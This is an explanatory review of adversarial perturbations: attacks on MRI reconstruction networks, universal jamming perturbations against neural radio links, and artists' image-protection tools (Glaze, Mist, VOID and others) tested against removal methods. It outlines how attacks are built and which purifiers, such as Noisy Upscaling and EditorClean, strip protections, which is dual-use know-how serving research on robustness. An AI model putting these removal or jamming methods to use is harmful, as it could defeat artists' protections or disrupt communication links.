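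A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the picture. Skipping some of them shortens the scan, but many images then fit the same data. Classical methods choose among these images by a fixed rule, such as preferring those with few abrupt changes, while a neural network learns from earlier scans what a plausible image looks like.

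Filling in missing information can make any method unstable, whether it uses a neural network or a classical algorithm. Suppose a scanner records the sum of two pixel values at full strength but their difference at only a hundredth of its strength. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the measurements (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). The images are 1.41 apart but the measurements are only 0.02 apart, so a method must magnify that small difference about 70 times to reconstruct both images correctly.

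Antun and colleagues tested six networks and reported three kinds of instability in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. Almost invisible perturbations could cause severe artefacts, a small structural change such as a tumour could be missing from the reconstruction, and some networks did worse when given more measurements. Classical methods remained stable on the same perturbed data. But Antun and colleagues had used the networks' gradients to find the perturbations, so these were worst cases for the networks and not for the classical methods.

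Two groups then attacked each method separately. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) searched for the worst perturbation of the measurements for several networks and for total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability. It found standard networks resilient to these attacks and to random noise. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found that small perturbations could harm trained networks, untrained networks and classical methods.

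These two studies differ on how serious the danger is, but both give evidence that instability is not unique to networks. A particular network can still be much less stable than a classical method, depending on its training and design.

Attacks on medical scans are mostly used to model the worst possible noise, since few people have a reason or an opportunity to tamper with the data. Random noise rarely points in the worst direction. If it spreads evenly over 100,000 measured values, typically only about 0.3% of its length lies along any given direction. An attack can therefore show how badly a reconstruction could fail, but not how often such failures would happen in a hospital.

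### A transmitter and receiver trained as one autoencoder

A radio link can be treated as an autoencoder, with the transmitter as the encoder and the receiver as the decoder. *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) studies a system whose encoder turns one of 16 messages into 14 numbers that describe a radio signal. The channel adds noise, and the decoder chooses the most probable message. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce errors. Unlike an image autoencoder, which removes redundancy, this one protects against noise by using far more numbers than 16 messages need.

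An attacker broadcasts a perturbation p, so the decoder receives y = x + n + p, where x is the signal and n the noise. The attack bypasses the encoder. Since the attacker doesn't know which message is being sent, Sadeghi and Larsson built one universal perturbation:

1. Draw a random message and random noise, and add the current perturbation.
2. If the decoder still recovers the message, follow the gradient of its loss to find an extra perturbation that causes an error.
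3. Add the extra part, and scale down the total if it exceeds the power limit.

They repeated these steps for 10 random messages. In simulations, the perturbation raised the share of wrongly decoded messages by orders of magnitude and did more harm than random jamming of the same power. Perturbations built on one autoencoder also worked on another with a different design, even without exact timing.

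Sadeghi and Larsson compared the second autoencoder with a classical system that used a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits. Without interference, the two were about equally reliable. With interference a quarter as strong as the signal, the Hamming system made fewer errors under both jamming and the attack. The jamming comparison is fair, but the attack comparison is not, because the attack was designed for autoencoders. The first tests on medical scans had the same imbalance. At this power, an attacker who knew which Hamming codeword was being sent could push the signal about three quarters of the way to the point where the decoder makes an error, leaving much less room for noise.

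### The gradient and the most damaging disturbance

*Secure Distributed RIS-MIMO over Double Scattering Channels* (Bui, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more realistic link, with 16 antennas at each end and obstacles blocking the direct path. The signal reflects off up to four reconfigurable panels, each with 32 elements that reflect it with an adjustable delay. Neural networks control the transmitter, the panels and the receiver.

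They argue that the most damaging disturbance to the received signal points along the gradient of the decoder's loss. They use the same linear estimate as the fast gradient sign method, but with an L2 limit on the disturbance instead of an L∞ limit. The argument covers only a single received signal and a disturbance small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, so it does not prove that the gradient gives the best universal disturbance for many messages.

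The attacker's signal also has to travel over the air. Bui and colleagues first compute the disturbance they want at the receiver, then undo the effect of the attacker's own channel to find what to transmit. This wastes power on weak paths. Suppose one path delivers the signal at full strength and another at a tenth, and the loss rises equally fast with both received values. Undoing the channel means sending a signal ten times as strong along the weak path as along the strong one. Sending mostly along the strong path would raise the loss about five times as much for the same transmitted power. The simulated attack is therefore probably not the strongest possible.

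The table gives the approximate share of symbols decoded wrongly. The middle column is for a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. The last column gives the share at which errors leveled off when the attack was as strong as the signal.

| Panels | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.04% | 1% |
| Three | 0.006% | 5% |
| Four | 0.001% | 8% |

Adding panels made the link more reliable when there was no attack, but it also made the link more vulnerable to attack, probably because every panel also reflects the attacker's signal towards the receiver.

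As a defence, Bui and colleagues retrained the system with a precomputed universal perturbation added to the received signals, which increased training time by only about 5%. With four panels, the defended system under attack reached an error rate of 0.01% at about 3 decibels, compared with 8.5 decibels for the original system. The 8.5 figure appears to be for the original system without an attack, since its error rate under a strong attack stayed far above 0.01%.

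If so, the defended system did better under attack than the original did without one. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, so this result suggests that the original system was not well trained. The paper also does not state whether the attack was recomputed for the retrained decoder, a step Sadeghi and Larsson had warned an attacker could take. An earlier defence, *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021), trains the autoencoder against a second network that keeps generating new perturbations, though on a simpler link with single antennas.

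### A genetic search for the same disturbance

The share of wrongly decoded messages changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and gradient attacks use the decoder's loss instead. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) maximise this share directly with a genetic algorithm called PAGA. It maintains 100 candidate perturbations, which it combines and randomly alters over 250 generations. After each generation it keeps mainly those that cause the most errors, and it scales all candidates to the power limit. The evolution uses no gradients, but some of the starting candidates come from a fast gradient method.

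The tests used simulated links like that of Sadeghi and Larsson. At 63% of the signal's power, PAGA caused errors in about 20% of messages on the link with 16 possible messages, compared with 0.9% for random jamming. Across the links tested at this power, its error rates were roughly two to six times those of two gradient attacks, Sadeghi and Larsson's and one using projected gradient descent.

Bui and colleagues had called gradient attacks near-optimal, but these results are evidence against that claim for universal perturbations. They do not show that genetic search is better in general, because the gradient attacks ran much faster and Ho and colleagues gave equal numbers of evaluations only to the evolutionary methods. A gradient attack with more restarts and more random messages might match the genetic search. The search also covered only 14 numbers for the link with 16 messages, whereas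 a small colour photo has many thousands.

Random noise can make an attack seem far more effective during its search than it is. PAGA tests each candidate perturbation with one noise draw per message, which favours perturbations that happened to be tested with noise that helped cause errors. At a quarter of the signal's power, the selected perturbations appeared to cause errors in 68% of messages during the search, but only 24% with fresh noise. Using ten draws per message lowered the apparent rate to 39% and took six times as long, but the final perturbations were no more damaging.

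## Image protection in use: user studies and removal tests

Illustrators publish their work online to attract customers, and many fear losing commissions to people who use image generators to imitate their style. Photographers and people who appear in photos face the risk of false or harmful edits. All of them can apply a protective perturbation without help from a website or a model's developer.

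Glaze and Mist are the two most popular image protection tools for artists. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that people had downloaded protection tools more than a million times, after coverage in the New York Times, CNN and Scientific American.

### How Glaze protects a painting

Glaze is a desktop program with three intensity settings. It runs a targeted latent attack on the generator's encoder, and the target is the same painting in a different style:

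1. Use CLIP to measure how far the artist's pictures are from each of 50 stock styles.
2. Pick a style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance.
3. Redraw each painting in that style with a diffusion model.
4. Perturb the original painting so that its latent code approaches the code of the redrawn one.

The attack objective is

minimise ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(xₛ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

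where xₛ is the redrawn painting and p is the visible change allowed. The penalty is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds p. With p = 0.05, for example, a distance of 0.04 costs nothing and a distance of 0.07 costs 0.02α. A generator fine-tuned on the result should learn the wrong style, such as Van Gogh's instead of Edvard Munch's.

Shawn Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, recruited artists as judges for their own evaluation. The artists saw four generated pictures next to four originals and said whether the imitation had succeeded. They judged it successful in 96% of cases when the art was unprotected, but in only 6% when Glaze had protected it. The developers of Glaze and Mist also reported that their tools withstood some forms of purification, which processes a picture to remove the perturbation before a model uses it.

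### A user study of imitation from protected art

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting, Mist's encoder attack and Anti-DreamBooth. The last two used a perturbation budget of 8/255. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected versions of 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They assumed that a forger could find no unprotected pictures by the same artist, which favours the protection.

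They compared fine-tuning on the protected pictures as they were with four removal methods:

- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the pictures.
- DiffPure adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it, which can take the perturbation away too.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a diffusion model.
- IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS, a 2023 method that adjusts a picture until the autoencoder reproduces it accurately. It is the only one of the four that needs the generator's weights.

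For each of ten prompts, five paid online workers compared a picture generated from protected art with one generated from the same artist's unprotected art. They chose which picture had higher quality and, ignoring quality, which fitted the artist's style better. The table gives the percentage of votes for the picture from protected art. A rate of 50% means the judges had no preference, and very strong protection would bring it close to 0%.

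| Protection and question | No removal | Gaussian noising | IMPRESS++ | DiffPure | Noisy Upscaling | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth, quality | 11.6 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 45.0 | 56.6 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, style | 21.8 | 31.2 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 52.4 |
| Glaze, quality | 22.2 | 29.6 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 56.6 |
| Glaze, style | 30.8 | 35.4 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 51.2 |
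| Mist, quality | 9.0 | 21.0 | 37.4 | 35.8 | 42.8 | 62.0 |
| Mist, style | 19.4 | 35.4 | 31.6 | 37.4 | 44.2 | 53.4 |

Glaze protected art less well than its developers' figures imply, even when nobody tried to remove it. If imitation fails for 4% of unprotected cases and succeeds for 6% of protected ones, the imitation made from protected art can win at most about 10% of comparisons. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning, which an artist can't control. The developers' script produced worse imitations even from unprotected art, and it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper named version 2.1.

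Noisy Upscaling removed most of the remaining protection. Hönig and colleagues conclude that pictures produced by their best methods are, on average, indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because all six averages for Noisy Upscaling are below 50% and only the "best of four" column exceeds 50%. That column uses the method that the judges rated most successful for each prompt. If the votes that selected a picture also scored it, luck would raise the result. For example, if five judges rate four pictures that each have a 40% chance of winning any vote, the highest-scoring picture will receive about 62% of its votes on average.

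The results also varied between artists. When Noisy Upscaling was used to remove Glaze, the quality score was 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for both Edward Hopper and Alphonse Mucha. Removal was least effective for artists whose style the generator imitated poorly even from unprotected art, so some of the apparent protection came from the generator's limits. The tools give artists no way to check how well they are protected.

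### What judges add to image metrics

Image metrics can miss what a forger's customer cares about, which is whether a picture looks good and resembles the artist's work. In tests by Xue and colleagues, people's rankings were the opposite of those based on FID. Glaze's developers similarly objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS relied on automated metrics. They also wrote that purification had little effect for artists whose work the generator had not already learned well. Hönig and colleagues tested this second objection and found that Noisy Upscaling had similar success rates on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

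Judges can also distinguish damage to image quality from damage to style. With the protection left in place, pictures generated from Mist-protected art won 9% of votes on quality but 19% on style, so some of the damage was visible flaws rather than a loss of the artist's style.

A preference rate of 50% can mean that two imitations are equally good or equally poor. Asking whether an imitation succeeds at all, as Glaze's developers did, avoids this problem. Hönig and colleagues preferred a comparison because they considered it easier for people to answer, and because a generator may fail to imitate an artist even without protection.

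Hönig and colleagues used ordinary viewers as judges instead of artists, and argue that these viewers' opinions matter because they may buy the art. Most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the protection tools' limits, although a few confirmed that the imitations of their own style had worked. A pilot study had produced answers barely better than chance, so they added checks to filter out careless answers.

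Preference rates and image metrics come from laboratory experiments, which do not measure how often forgers try to remove a perturbation or whether protected artists lose fewer customers. A download count does not measure how many pictures artists protected or how many unprotected ones remained online. A tool that fails against Noisy Upscaling may still hinder a forger who does not process the pictures at all.

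### The developers' replies and the disadvantage of moving first

Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the developers before publication. Mist's developers pointed to a newer version, Mist v2. Glaze had also released version 2.0, which its developers described as significantly more robust against the newest AI models. Hönig and colleagues tested both updates on one contemporary artist's cartoon-like pictures. They found that the perturbations were more visible but that Noisy Upscaling still allowed close imitation. They judged these results by eye and did not repeat the user study.

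Glaze's developers then released version 2.1, which targets the removal methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues reply that an update cannot protect pictures already online. An artist can replace an old file with a newly protected one, but an archive may still hold the old copy, and a forger with even a few weakly protected pictures will imitate the style more easily.

This disadvantage applies to every protective perturbation. The owner has to choose it before publishing, while a forger can wait for better models and removal methods and try several of them. The perturbation has to survive every method the forger tries. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent methods, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving them all. Real methods are not independent, so this is only an illustration. With attacks on classifiers, the attacker usually has the advantage, because they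 can study a finished model before choosing the perturbation.

### Perturbations shaped to survive processing

BlurGuard and VOID try to overcome this disadvantage by making the perturbation harder to remove. BlurGuard starts from the observation that most protections add too much fine detail. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so broad patterns carry most of it and a purifier can detect excess fine detail as noise.

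Kim and colleagues measure this excess by splitting the picture into frequency bands and comparing the power Pᵦ in each band b before and after protection:

max over b: |log(Pᵦ(x + δ) / Pᵦ(x))|

If the perturbation doubles the power in one band, that band adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the measure. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as a face and a wall, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each to keep the measure low. It then holds those amounts fixed and optimises the perturbation with PhotoGuard's encoder attack plus a penalty on the measure.

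In one test, researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to edit 80 ImageNet pictures protected with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They also applied seven purification methods to each picture, including JPEG compression, DiffPure and Noisy Upscaling, and kept the result that left the least protection. A higher FID means stronger protection.

| Protection | FID before purification | FID after the most effective purification | Share kept |
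|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| Shortened AdvDM (score distillation) | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard kept nearly all of its effect after purification, but it was the weakest protection beforehand, and its lead over AdvDM afterwards was only about 10%. Its lead was larger for inpainting, which edits only part of a picture, with an FID of 163 against 134 for the next best method. Applying its blurring to Mist's objective instead of PhotoGuard's raised the score after purification from 91 to 138. The blurred perturbations were also less visible. Kim and colleagues did not design a purifier against BlurGuard for this comparison, so someone who knows how it works might remove more of the protection.

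Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, take a different approach. They argue that a diffusion model can often ignore a perturbation that points towards a false target, because the original subject still dominates the latent code. VOID instead tries to turn the output into noise:

maximise λ · Σσᵢ(x + δ) − s(n̂(zₜ, t, c) − n̂(zₜ, t))

The first term adds up the standard deviations that the encoder outputs for each latent number. If a latent number has a mean of 1, raising its standard deviation from 0.01 to 5 makes the sampled value almost entirely random. The second term, s, is the spread of the difference between noise predictions made with and without the prompt c. Reducing this spread weakens the signal that steers the picture towards the prompt. To hide the perturbation, VOID restricts it to the half of the pixels where people are least likely to notice a change, according to an estimate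 of human vision.

Across five datasets and six ways of imitating or editing pictures, VOID averaged an FID of 365, compared with 113 for the best of 24 other protections and 94 for Glaze. Every protection had a budget of 8/255. The Glaze application offers no such setting, so the Glaze result probably comes from a reimplementation rather than the program that artists use.

Processing also weakened VOID, but its protection was much stronger to begin with. With SDEdit, its FID fell from 299 to between 162 and 205 after added noise, smoothing, JPEG compression, upscaling or either of two versions of IMPRESS. A countermeasure aimed at how protective perturbations work lowered it to 113, close to the 121 that the best competing protection against editing reached without processing.

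Qiu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which they retrained the encoder and denoiser to edit protected pictures accurately. Each training run took about two hours and used about 79 gigabytes of graphics memory, but the edited pictures were still badly blurred. On two newer transformer models, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, VOID's FID was only 105 and 87, and the edits had distorted colours and content but did not turn into noise. Human judges would add useful evidence on results like these. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is not absolute and that future adaptive attacks may weaken it.

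### Purification with a different model

An owner usually computes a perturbation on one publicly available model, but a stranger may process or edit the picture with another. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (March 2026) tested how much protection remains when the models differ. They built six protections against Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ran 2,100 inpainting edits.

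Their purifier, EditorClean, uses a transformer instead of the U-Net that the protections targeted. They trained it on ordinary public pictures with added noise, without any protected pictures or knowledge of how the protections worked. The table compares edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals, so a lower FID means less protection remains.

| Protection | No purification | JPEG | EditorClean |
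|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| AdvPaint | 79 | 38 | 21 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53 | 29 | 20 |
| Mist | 72 | 47 | 30 |
| PhotoGuard | 70 | 47 | 34 |
| Shortened AdvDM | 43 | 39 | 22 |
| Unprotected picture | – | 14 | 19 |

A purifier also changes unperturbed pictures, so the last row is the baseline for the others. With EditorClean, this change alone gives an FID of 19. DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint therefore lost almost all their effect, while PhotoGuard and Mist kept some. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, all six protections ended with an FID between 19 and 21.

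Changing the editor without purifying the picture had mixed effects. The same perturbations still disrupted Stable Diffusion 2.0, with FIDs from 41 to 68. Hönig and colleagues note that versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, which may be why protection carries over within this family. Zhao and colleagues also gave protected pictures to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and three other editors from outside the family, and all five edited them about as well as clean ones. These are only a few examples, without measurements, but they suggest that a user could bypass a protection without knowing it was there.

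After one successful purification, anyone can edit the clean copy repeatedly with any model, hence the title *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. The copy can also serve as training data. In a test of textual inversion on three artists' work, CLIP recognised the right style in 0.7% of pictures generated from Mist-protected art, 99.3% after EditorClean had purified it, and 99.7% when the art had never been protected. Hönig and colleagues consider CLIP unreliable for judging style, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

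EditorClean also weakens protections built against a transformer instead of a U-Net. When Zhao and colleagues rebuilt three of the protections against the transformer editor Step1X-Edit, EditorClean lowered their FIDs from 118–126 to 52–57. The six protections in the main test did not include BlurGuard or VOID, so it is unclear how well either would withstand this kind of purifier. Xu and colleagues report that a method designed to restore the match between a protected picture and its latent code removes protection better than DiffPure and IMPRESS. The method needs the generator's weights, but the user doesn't have to know which protection the owner used.

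### Protection built into the released model

A model's developer could also help protect images. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) proposed four requirements for models whose weights anyone can download. The model should block misuse of protected images, work normally on unprotected ones, support the tools people already use, and resist attempts to retrain the protection away.

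In their experiment, they retrained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reconstruct any picture carrying a Mist perturbation as a high-contrast pattern. The perturbation serves as a trigger, so it can be much weaker than usual, with a budget of 2/255. SRL-VAE, described earlier, instead retrained the same kind of encoder to ignore perturbations.

Anyone who downloads the weights can try to reverse this training. Kang and colleagues tested this by retraining the encoder on 73 Monet paintings so that protected pictures came out clean again. They had trained some models to keep their protection after simulated attacks, which were either very short or as long as a full pass through the training data. The protection score below is the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, averaged over 100 artworks. The last column shows how much each new autoencoder's reconstructions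 of unprotected pictures typically differ from the original autoencoder's, per pixel value, as a share of the pixel range.

| Model | Protection at release | After 20 passes of retraining | Change to clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | – | – |
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 2.9% |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 3.2% |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 5.2% |

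The first two protected models fell below the original model's score after a single pass. The third kept most of its protection, but its reconstructions are less accurate for all users, including those who never asked for protection. A second training run with the same settings kept only 0.495. The score is also limited because LPIPS cannot distinguish the intended pattern from the shapeless texture that the edits produced late in the attack.

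Kang and colleagues state several limits. They tested only one perturbation budget (2/255), one base model, one protection tool and one removal attack, which changed only the encoder and was not tailored to the defence. They did not test purification, which could remove the trigger before the model receives the picture. The proposal also assumes that nobody can obtain the original weights, because an attacker who had them could put them back. The experiment used a public model as a stand-in, although its original weights are available.

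Even with these assumptions, the protection works only if the stranger uses that developer's model. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". They advise against relying on it to publish any work if an edited version would be unacceptable to the owner.
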